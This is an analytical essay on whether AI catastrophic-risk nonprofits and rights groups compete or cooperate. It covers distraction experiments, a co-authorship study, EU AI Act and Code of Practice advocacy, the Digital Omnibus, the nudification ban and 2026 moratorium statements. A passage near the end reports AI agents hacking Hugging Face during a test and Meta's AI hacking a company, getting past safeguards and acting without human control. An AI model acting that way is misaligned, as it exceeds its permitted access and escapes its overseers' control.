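The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would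 be.

| Study | Date in 2024 | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on the rated impact of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Not measured on this scale |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Down 0.42 points out of 10 |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Up 0.11 points out of 10 |

As expected, the existential-risk headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. In Study 1 they also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. This second effect was weaker in Study 3 and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

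The result that most resembles distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2. After the same correction, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to see whether such results would replicate, and this one did not. Study 3 found a small rise instead, well within chance. The reported P value for that rise implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the study can rule out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least among its own participants, but not a fall of 0.1.

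The two studies also differed in ways that could matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Each person rated one statement from each category of risk in Study 2, but every statement in Study 3. Seeing a full list of harms might have reminded people of dangers they would otherwise have neglected.

Throughout the experiments, people were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of the two about equally. These results count against the claim that talk of extinction has already captured public opinion, at least in the United States.

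The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show what a year of alarming coverage would do. The paper cites research on British headlines to support its remark that alarmist coverage often takes up existential-risk themes, but that does not show whether newspapers then ran fewer stories about discrimination. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

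### Officials' time is limited in a way that public concern is not

Survey respondents can rate both kinds of danger nine out of ten, but an official with one free afternoon before a deadline has to choose which briefing to read, however worried the public becomes. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that the public is being distracted, but they don't address the worry of critics such as Venkatasubramanian about what lawmakers do with a single opportunity to legislate.

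Public opinion doesn't translate directly into official priorities either. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 Eurobarometer survey in which 78% of Europeans said it was important for public authorities to shape AI and digital technologies to respect people's rights and values. In 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen parts of the AI Act and the EU's data-protection rules.

There is some reason to think catastrophic-risk nonprofits compete with rights groups for officials' attention. In its 2023 review, the Fund complained that the Future of Life Institute attends many of the same policy forums as rights groups and presents itself as civil society. Policymakers who read the institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development might take it for "the civil society view" and consult no one else. One nonprofit could plausibly displace another this way without taking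 its funding, but the Fund did not identify a policymaker who had made this mistake.

Records of meetings offer a partial check. The LobbyFacts entry for The Future Society lists seven meetings with commissioners, their staff or directors-general up to September 2024, five of them on the AI Act. The older entry for EDRi lists 22 on all subjects. Four of The Future Society's five AI Act meetings took place between October 2023 and March 2024, when the EU was settling the Act's final text and planning the AI Office, so the group evidently had access at an important time. But the entries do not show whether a rights group asked for the same slot, and the Commission does not publish meetings with more junior officials, who do much of the drafting.

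The evidence from laws and summit programmes is mixed. At the two-day Bletchley summit, most of the time for discussing risks went to catastrophic ones. This looks like crowding out, though the host had chosen that scope. In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report safety tests of the most powerful models and also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. A long legal text has more room for a new subject than a two-day meeting does. Neither example shows how much attention present harms would have received without the concern about catastrophic risk. Measuring that would require counting the hearings, meetings and pages on each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and comparing the counts with those from a similar policy area that had no debate about extinction.

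More recently, rights groups have lost time mainly to the Commission's attempt to rewrite existing law. In a March 2026 briefing for funders, the European AI & Society Fund described small teams working through 300 pages of technical proposals known as the Digital Omnibus. Defending the AI Act kept them from developing their own agenda. The Fund attributed the proposals to the EU's drive for competitiveness, American hostility to regulation and intense lobbying by technology companies.

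The same negotiations also produced a success on a present harm, the ban on AI tools that create sexualised images of people without their consent. Lawmakers pressed for it after a scandal over such images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it has since become law. Far more people were talking about superintelligence than in 2023, yet one well-publicised abuse was enough to get the ban into a bill meant to reduce regulation. This is only one case, but it suggests that lawmakers' attention depends heavily on events.

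### Do researchers in the two camps work together?

Officials also rely on researchers and appoint them to panels and drafting groups. If researchers who study catastrophic risk rarely work with those who study present harms, an official who consults one group may hear little about the other's subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups collaborate.

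The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It searched them for 114 keywords associated with AI safety and 102 associated with AI ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that belonged to neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper was "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if they came from both. The two fields were almost the same size at these conferences, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

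Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations took place within a field. If pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%, given the number of authors in each field.

The 83.1% almost certainly leaves out mixed authors, whose papers included keywords from both lists. They made up 2,328 (51%) of the 4,564 authors on the map. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. Both percentages hold if, for every 100 collaborations between the two fields, there were about 277 among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers. In that case, 491 of 591 collaborations were within a field, which gives 83.1% without counting any that involved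 mixed authors. The result therefore describes collaborations among specialists in either field, not all collaborations in the two fields.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers are divided, but some of the evidence that the links between them depend on a few people is weak. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels so that they no longer meant anything. Most large research networks depend on a few prolific authors. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

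None of this measures competition. Two groups can work apart because they have different training, attend different conferences and apply to different funders, in which case neither takes much from the other. Roytburg and Miller describe the argument that existential risk diverts talent, funding and attention, but explicitly decline to judge it. Co-authorship also misses people who use each other's work without writing papers together.

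Roytburg and Miller do think the separation affects policy. They argue that major international reports on AI safety, such as the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, have largely neglected bias and fairness. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that rights groups used that report to argue against the Code's third draft. Roytburg and Miller are more persuasive when they suggest, as one remedy, shared tests in which a model has to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and also treat different groups of people fairly. A regulator could adopt such a test without first deciding which camp's concerns matter more.

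## Where did the two camps back the same binding rules in the EU?

Campaigners can back the same law without sharing research, funders or reasons. The EU is a good place to look for this because it has adopted binding rules on AI and organisations there often sign public letters. The two camps could cooperate in three ways. In a joint campaign, organisations from both camps agree on a common text or plan. In parallel advocacy, they ask for the same rule separately. In mere agreement, one camp campaigns for a rule and the other has at some point expressed support for it.

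### General-purpose models in the AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use. It would have placed duties on a company selling software to rank job applicants, but none on the developer of the model inside that software. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying to change this in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It argued that developers of general-purpose systems could find and fix faults more easily than the smaller European firms that built products on those systems.

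Rights groups made a similar case. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, published a policy brief backed by more than 50 experts. They wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models throughout their development and use, and they opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. That summer, in the civil society statement published by Amnesty International, European groups asked for clear duties on the original developers, so that those duties would not fall on smaller companies and users.

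Both camps wanted the company that built an AI model to be responsible for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute later explained this shared argument by comparing models to car engines. Governments set safety standards for an engine once, and do not test it again in every vehicle that uses it. AI Now stressed harms that models were already causing, while the Future of Life Institute was more concerned about what future models might do.

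The two camps seem to have made this case separately, and they faced strong opposition. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models. The next month, in 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on binding duties for providers, with heavier ones for models that carry systemic risk.

That was much more than the Commission had proposed in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory still saw the deal as a success for technology companies, because negotiators had weakened most of the binding duties and left important protections for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code. Advocacy from both camps may have helped keep some duties in the law, but the launch of ChatGPT probably did more to put them there, because it made general-purpose AI a political issue that legislators could no longer leave out.

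### Who wanted outside experts to test the models?

The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but does not require anyone outside the company to do so. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits hoped the Code would require outside evaluation. Rights groups mainly demanded that every provider assess risks to fundamental rights. The two demands are compatible in principle, since outside evaluators could test for those risks.

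The chairs included a decision tree in the Code's second draft to show when a company would have to use outside assessors before releasing a model. In her CSIS analysis, Laura Caroli called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour, because only a few remaining cases would require outside assessment. Companies had feared that an external assessment would amount to official approval of the model, and the chairs stated that it would not. Long-termist organisations still wanted external assessment to be mandatory, and Caroli noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed.

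At that stage the camps were mostly pressing their own points. Pulse-Z, a news site, described two sets of complaints in early 2025. Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz objected that the draft treated risks to people's rights as an extra. A separate group concerned with AI safety, which included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the drafters with four requests:

- independent assessment of models should be mandatory;
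- assessors should have more time to examine risky systems before release;
- the Code should set levels of danger above which a company may not use a model;
- there should be a way to deal with risks that nobody has yet thought of.

None of these requests applies only to extinction risk. Outside assessors with more time could test a model for racial bias as well as for its ability to help with bioweapons, if the Code required it.

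#### Support for rights assessment

At least one catastrophic-risk nonprofit, The Future Society, supported the rights groups' demand by signing the March 2025 letter that CDT published. Avaaz and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) also signed it, but the Future of Life Institute did not. This was a small joint campaign, because the organisations agreed on a detailed text and sent it to the responsible commissioner while the drafters could still change the Code.

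#### Support for external assessment

Support in the other direction was less explicit. The March letter's signatories counted independent external assessment among the benefits that the third draft was undermining, because companies could limit what the assessors looked at, but they did not ask for it to be compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which also signed, separately welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but regretted in the same statement that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks.

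A second letter came closer to combining the two demands. On 25 June 2025 more than 40 academics and civil society organisations, including Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has warned about human extinction, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they called for mandatory third-party testing and for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also argued that a weak Code would shift the work of complying with the AI Act to start-ups and other small firms. Both camps had made much the same argument during the negotiations on the Act.

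Accounts differ on whether the letter also dealt with rights. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* says the letter's writers complained that the March draft had made assessments of fundamental rights optional. CAIDP presents that complaint as its own. CAIDP is probably more reliable here, since it took part in the Code process and Russell sits on its board. If so, the letter shows that CAIDP supported both demands, but not that Hinton or Russell did.

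Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, signed what appears to be the same letter. In ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks*, she defended the rules with examples any rights group might have used, including discrimination, police surveillance and social scoring. People worried about quite different dangers could evidently sign the same request for third-party testing.

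#### What the final Code required

Both demands ended up as conditional duties. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but only have to assess them fully if they find them to be systemic. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company may have to bring in outside evaluators when its model poses greater risks than models already on the EU market. A company should therefore expect to need them for a model that is noticeably better at designing viruses than any available rival, but might not for a slightly cheaper version of an existing model.

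This was less than either camp wanted, but more than some companies had been willing to accept. The final Code treated rights better than the third draft had, so the March letter, sent between the two, may have helped. But the eight negotiators of the AI Act had made the same complaint a few days before it, and the Commission probably found legislators harder to ignore than nonprofits. The June letter came too late to do much, because the chairs presented the final text eight days later.

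### Shared complaints about company influence

The camps also agreed about who was weakening the Code. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "actually disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". He also pointed to pressure from the Trump administration. The same investigation included ARTICLE 19's complaints about access and Pour Demain's milder view that the arrangement was a compromise.

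The most direct collaboration was the article that Nemitz and Oueslati published on 30 June 2025, which was mainly about bargaining power. Nemitz had been the Commission director responsible for fundamental rights and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, so they were well placed to address both sides of the debate about the Code.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it. This let each company threaten to withhold its signature until the drafters removed whatever it disliked. Meta had announced in February, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, which suggested to them that its decision had little to do with the contents.

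They thought the Commission was giving in to a weak threat, because a company that refused to sign would still have to obey the AI Act. The Commission could also adopt the Code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way to assess compliance. They expected companies to complain and then comply, as Google did after claiming it could not handle requests to remove personal information from its services.

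This was a good account of the companies' incentives, but its legal remedy did not last, because the Commission lost the power to give the Code general validity in July 2026. Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that American judges would punish companies for ignoring the Code. That was speculative, since a US court does not have to treat a voluntary European document as the standard of care.

Ten days later, Uuk made a related case with Caroli in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025). They called the providers' private workshops understandable, because the companies would have to carry out the measures, but noted that civil society had not received the same treatment. Caroli and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe had earlier criticized the Code's third draft for neglecting rights, so Caroli worked on the same Code with people from both camps.

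Individuals wrote these articles together, while the organisations made their complaints separately. Neither the articles nor the complaints opened the provider workshops to nonprofits, but together they make it hard to argue that the two camps saw each other as the main obstacle in Brussels in the summer of 2025.

### Opposition to delaying the AI Act

By then companies were asking for more than a weaker Code. On 3 July 2025, 46 chief executives of European companies asked the EU for a two-year pause on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. A few days earlier, 33 start-up founders and investors had complained that companies could not comply with unfinished rules.

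Both camps opposed a delay. Caroli and Uuk replied that companies had known the timetable since the Act was published and that a pause would penalise those that had already prepared. They also cited surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to proceed on schedule.

Rights groups organised their own response. According to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025), ECNL, CDT Europe, EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC drafted a letter together. They sent it to the Commission on 9 July with the signatures of 43 organisations and nine individuals. Companies wanted a delay because technical standards were late, but the signatories argued in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) that company representatives were mainly responsible for the slow progress on those standards.

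Of the 43 signatories to the rights camp's letter, only The Future Society was clearly a catastrophic-risk nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute made the same demand a day later in Uuk's article, so the two camps mostly advocated for it separately.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package amending several digital laws, which the Commission presented as simplification. Rights groups had already begun a larger campaign against the package, but catastrophic-risk nonprofits no longer signed the rights groups' main letters.

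| Letter | Main demand | Clear catastrophic-risk nonprofits that signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Restore fundamental rights to the Code's systemic risks | The Future Society |
| July 2025 | Do not delay or reopen the AI Act | The Future Society |
| November 2025 | Do not reopen the AI Act, data-protection law or other digital laws | None |
| Spring 2026 | Reject the Omnibus changes to the AI Act | None |

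The November letter, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), had 133 signatories, including trade unions, environmental groups and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Much of it concerned device tracking and personal data protection. A nonprofit that works on dangerous AI models might reasonably have thought those subjects were outside its remit.

That explanation does not fit Amnesty International's spring 2026 letter, *Safeguard the AI Act*, which was only about the AI Act. The 40 organisations behind it asked the European Parliament and national governments to reject the changes, and complained that the Commission had not assessed their impact or consulted the public properly.

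A better explanation may be that the Omnibus threatened the rights groups' rules more than those of the catastrophic-risk nonprofits. The chief executives had asked for a pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but the EU delayed only the duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits had won most of what they cared about in that part of the Act. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society seem to have made no prominent statement on the Omnibus, so their reasons are uncertain. Rights groups may not even have asked them to sign.

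### What did the Omnibus change?

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Omnibus by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March 2026, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). Legislators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Omnibus became law in July.

The new rules delay the duties for high-risk uses such as policing, education and hiring until 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine rights organisations warned that systems already on the market by the new deadlines may avoid the full duties unless their makers substantially modify them. Companies therefore have a reason to start selling risky products before the deadline.

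Rights groups prevented one of the changes they most feared. Under the AI Act, a company whose product falls in a high-risk area may decide that the product isn't high-risk, but it must record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to remove this requirement. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* reports that more than 50 organisations and experts opposed the removal in a letter. Both the Parliament and the national governments rejected the Commission's proposal.

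They kept the entry but reduced the information it must contain. A company that exempts its hiring software will still have to register it, but will no longer have to state publicly why it exempted the software or in which countries it sells it. Journalists and campaigners will be able to see that the company claimed an exemption, but may struggle to challenge its reasoning.

Legislators also kept the rule that some users of high-risk systems, such as public authorities, must assess the effects on fundamental rights. But they moved AI in industrial machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into separate product-safety law. EDRi and its partners blamed this on pressure from industry and the German government. They thought the overall result was bad enough to ask members of the Parliament to vote against it.

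The rights groups' campaign changed the law in a few places but did not stop the delay. The groups worked together, with almost no visible help from the catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

#### More power for the AI Office

One part of the Omnibus suited both camps. It gave the AI Office wider powers, including oversight of some AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the plan for more central supervision in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provided that the AI Office had enough resources. The signatories of the June 2025 letter had also wanted a larger safety unit. Both groups wanted a stronger regulator, but there is no sign that they coordinated.

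Another open letter urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to make full use of the AI Office's powers over models with systemic risk. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists Yoshua Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament among its signatories. The best-known signatories were academics and politicians, so the letter is weak evidence of an alliance between nonprofits. Its effect is unclear. A Commission official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

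### Who won the ban on nudification apps?

The Omnibus that delayed protections also added a prohibition to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

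The immediate cause was the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over the images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The same month, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban nudification apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

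Child-protection groups then campaigned for the ban in two overlapping efforts. 5Rights led a coalition of children's, family and mental health organisations that sent a joint letter in February. Child Helpline International worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Dutch group Offlimits and others on an international campaign, "No to Nudify". More than 430 institutions, organisations, companies and individuals supported the campaign's call, according to Child Helpline International's *Statement Calling for Ban of Nudify*.

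Their most important demand was that the ban cover general-purpose products. A ban limited to apps designed to undress people would have missed Grok, which has many other uses. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that the final ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they lack adequate safeguards against this misuse. A company that sells an ordinary image generator must therefore take reasonable steps to prevent it.

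Digital-rights groups also supported restrictions, with more reservations about the wording. In April, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, called for mandatory consent for depictions of real people and reasonable safeguards with continuous monitoring, but warned against overregulating open-source AI. EDRi and its partners later accepted that the ban addressed real harms but called it rushed. The AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices, and they feared that using the Omnibus instead would make it easier to reopen the law for worse purposes.

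5Rights and Child Helpline International both attribute the ban to their own advocacy. They deserve some of the credit, but the 57 legislators had asked for a ban before the February letter, so the scandal had already created political support for one. The campaigners may have had more influence on how broad the ban was.

None of the named organisers was a catastrophic-risk nonprofit. The Future Society had signed the March 2025 letter, which also dealt with such images, but this shows only that it agreed with the aim of the later ban. Rights groups and child-protection organisations, with help from legislators, got a present harm banned in binding law without needing the catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

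### New coalitions in 2026

During the Omnibus negotiations, some organisations were building more permanent ties. The Centre for Future Generations became a founding member of the European Techno-Democracy Coalition in Leuven in March 2026, alongside Access Now, academics from KU Leuven, and companies such as the encrypted-email provider Proton and the social network Mastodon.

A second coalition, the Democratic Tech Alliance, began at the European Parliament in May. The opening panel included a speaker from the Centre for Future Generations, representatives of EDRi and Mozilla, and two members of the Parliament. The Centre later became a member alongside groups such as Internet Archive Europe and the Open Markets Institute's European branch.

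The Centre gives practical reasons for joining. Few European nonprofits have the resources to follow several technologies at once, and a coalition can sometimes get into a meeting that no single member could. The Centre says it can contribute its work on future risks and its tracking of how the EU enforces existing technology laws. In return, it can draw on organisations with long experience in human rights, consumer protection or competition policy.

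These are joint organisations, a closer form of cooperation than signing the same letter. But the Centre for Future Generations does not fit neatly into either camp, and the coalitions are mainly about democracy and Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Centre does not credit either coalition with a change to the AI Act or describe a common demand for binding rules on frontier AI.

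## How far do the two camps agree on global red lines or a moratorium?

By the autumn of 2026, organisations in both camps wanted governments to halt at least some work on advanced AI. They rarely said so in the same document, and rights groups disagreed among themselves about how much to halt and whether to do it through a single treaty.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", limits that every provider of advanced AI would have to respect. In March 2026, a wide range of mostly American organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which is about keeping humans in charge of AI.

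The other three came out in just over a week. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with CeSIA and The Future Society on 24 September, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable, which can then do the same research faster. Five days later, rights, labour and equality groups asked for an immediate moratorium on frontier AI in a statement reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

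On 2 October the MAP-AI project published an open letter with a more cautious programme. The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* summarises the letter. MAP-AI was one of the five coalitions that assessed the UN's first AI dialogue in July. A research centre at the National Law University Delhi runs the project with the Global Network Initiative, whose members include both technology companies and rights groups.

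### Who signed with whom?

| Statement | Organisers | Signatories from the rights camp | Signatories from the catastrophic-risk camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley) | Some leading human-rights figures | Many of the 70 or more organisations |
| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | Unions, consumer, democracy and child-safety groups | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI |
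| Self-improvement statement, 24 September 2026 | CeSIA, The Future Society, AI Safety Connect | Youth for Privacy | Most of the 22 organisations |
| Moratorium statement, 29 September 2026 | Lead organiser unclear | Most or all of the 60 or more organisations and experts | None known |
| MAP-AI letter, 2 October 2026 | Global Network Initiative and the Delhi centre | Many of the 84 signatories | None known |

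The Pro-Human declaration is the clearest case of the two camps endorsing one text. The Future of Life Institute lists it among its own projects, and more than 40 organisations appear as supporters. They include ControlAI and Pause AI, along with the consumer group Public Citizen, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers. CAIDP, which has ties to both camps, is also a supporter. The coalition is politically broad and includes both the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

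EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International are not among those supporters. The declaration therefore shows that American unions and consumer groups will sign alongside catastrophic-risk nonprofits, but it is weaker evidence that the European groups that complained about Bletchley and the Code would do the same.

The self-improvement statement drew its support almost entirely from the catastrophic-risk camp. By 28 September, its 22 organisational signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory and the research group FAR.AI. Youth for Privacy was the only clear rights group.

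The Red Lines call falls somewhere in between. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the UN General Assembly. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* reports that more than 200 prominent people backed it, including leading figures in human rights. But many of the organisations behind it worked specifically on AI safety, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. Individual rights advocates seem to have joined more readily than rights organisations did.

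### What would each statement stop?

The Pro-Human declaration is relevant here mainly because of who signed it. The other four statements deal with international rules, but their demands differ considerably.

| Statement | What should stop | Legal form | Enforcement | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call | Whatever crosses limits that governments have yet to define | International agreement by the end of 2026 | "Robust" mechanisms, not specified | Among the risks that AI could make worse |
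| Self-improvement statement | Recursive self-improvement, until it can be done safely | Negotiated international thresholds, with liability rules | Independent authority and auditors, shutdown mechanisms | Rights violations among the crises to prevent |
| Moratorium statement | Development, deployment and sale of all frontier AI | Immediate moratorium, then a binding agreement | Certification before release, civil and criminal liability | Described as already happening; human-rights checks required |
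| MAP-AI letter | No general halt | Several coordinated initiatives based on human-rights law | Open to due process, oversight and accountability | Central |

Suppose a company is about to train a model that could do most of the work of designing its successor, while a rival is training a better chatbot that could not. The moratorium statement would require both to stop. The self-improvement statement would stop only the first, once its work crossed a threshold that governments had agreed on and outsiders could verify. The Red Lines call would also stop only the first if governments put self-improvement on their list, which they might not. The MAP-AI letter would let both companies continue, subject to national laws and their responsibility to respect human rights.

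Rights groups asked for a much wider halt that week than the catastrophic-risk nonprofits did. This suggests that the catastrophic-risk camp is not alone in wanting to stop frontier AI, though the nonprofits may have chosen a request that governments were more likely to grant. Some of these nonprofits had backed wider halts before. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a pause in developing AI that surpasses human intelligence. More than 800 people had signed it by its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025).

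### A list that both camps could sign

The Red Lines call avoided a dispute by leaving governments to decide what to prohibit. Its short text names engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations" as risks.

In the CIVICUS interview, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps nonprofits use AI, described examples that the campaign offers to guide those decisions. One set concerns what people do with AI:

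- controlling nuclear weapons;
- using lethal autonomous weapons;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deceiving people by impersonating a human.

The other concerns what AI systems can do. Developers would not be allowed to release a system that could disrupt critical infrastructure, help make weapons of mass destruction or improve itself without human authorisation. People would also have to be able to switch off any system immediately if they lost control of it.

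Both camps can find their own priorities in these examples. The call resembles the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommended, but it also has the vagueness they warned about. "Red lines" can mean a ban on police facial recognition to one signatory and a ban on self-improving AI to another. If negotiators had time for only three prohibitions, the camps would again argue about which risks to put first.

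### What prompted the shift in September 2026?

Some rights groups had long refused to take catastrophic risk seriously. Access Now complained in an undated page, *UN Global Digital Compact*, that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" was draining regulators' energy while real abuses continued.

Rights groups' demands for a halt to some uses of frontier models began with concerns about war rather than superintelligence. In Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published in June, a group of organisations and individuals called on states to stop using AI tools, including large language models, for military targeting, and on companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They cited an NBC investigation that found Anthropic's Claude had played a role in supporting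 American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

The signatories of the June statement also rejected the usual remedy of keeping a "human in the loop". They argued that when software proposes targets quickly enough, the officer who approves them has no time to examine each one. They wanted states to stop all exports of systems for choosing human targets. For AI that supports non-lethal military decisions, they asked for a halt to exports until genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency were possible. The September statement later used the same form, a conditional moratorium, for frontier AI in general, and its signatories linked to the June text as an example of their earlier warnings.

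That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In August, *Por una IA al servicio de la ciudadanía* (2026), a petition to the EU institutions from the citizens' campaign group WeMove Europe, reported that Meta's AI had hacked a real company. It described this as the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had got past its safeguards and acted without human control. The petition asked for stronger data-protection laws and a moratorium on dangerous AI in the same sentence.

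In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone. By November, 1,386 had signed.

The company leaders followed on 12 September. Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Two days later the UN's human-rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of "unprecedented risks" in a letter to governments and AI developers, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Türk said these risks were not hypothetical and threatened the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security,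 according to la diaria's *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo* (2026).

The executives' call was probably the immediate trigger for the moratorium statement. The signatories treat it as "a significant admission" in their second paragraph. Some critics who had long suspected the motives behind such warnings could now cite the warnings as evidence that the companies' products were unsafe. Türk's letter may also have helped, because it used the language of human rights to describe dangers that catastrophic-risk nonprofits usually raise. But the June statement and the August petition show that the change had begun before the call or the letter.

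### What does the moratorium statement demand?

The signatories of the moratorium statement define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. They call on governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling such models, and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. They want companies to stop developing, deploying and selling the models, and to cooperate with independent regulators. They also want investors to pause their financing, disclose how much they have already put in, and press the companies they own to stop.

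The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

1. **Certification.** Independent assessors must examine each advanced model before release, against internationally agreed standards for both safety and human rights. The model must have effective containment and shutdown mechanisms.
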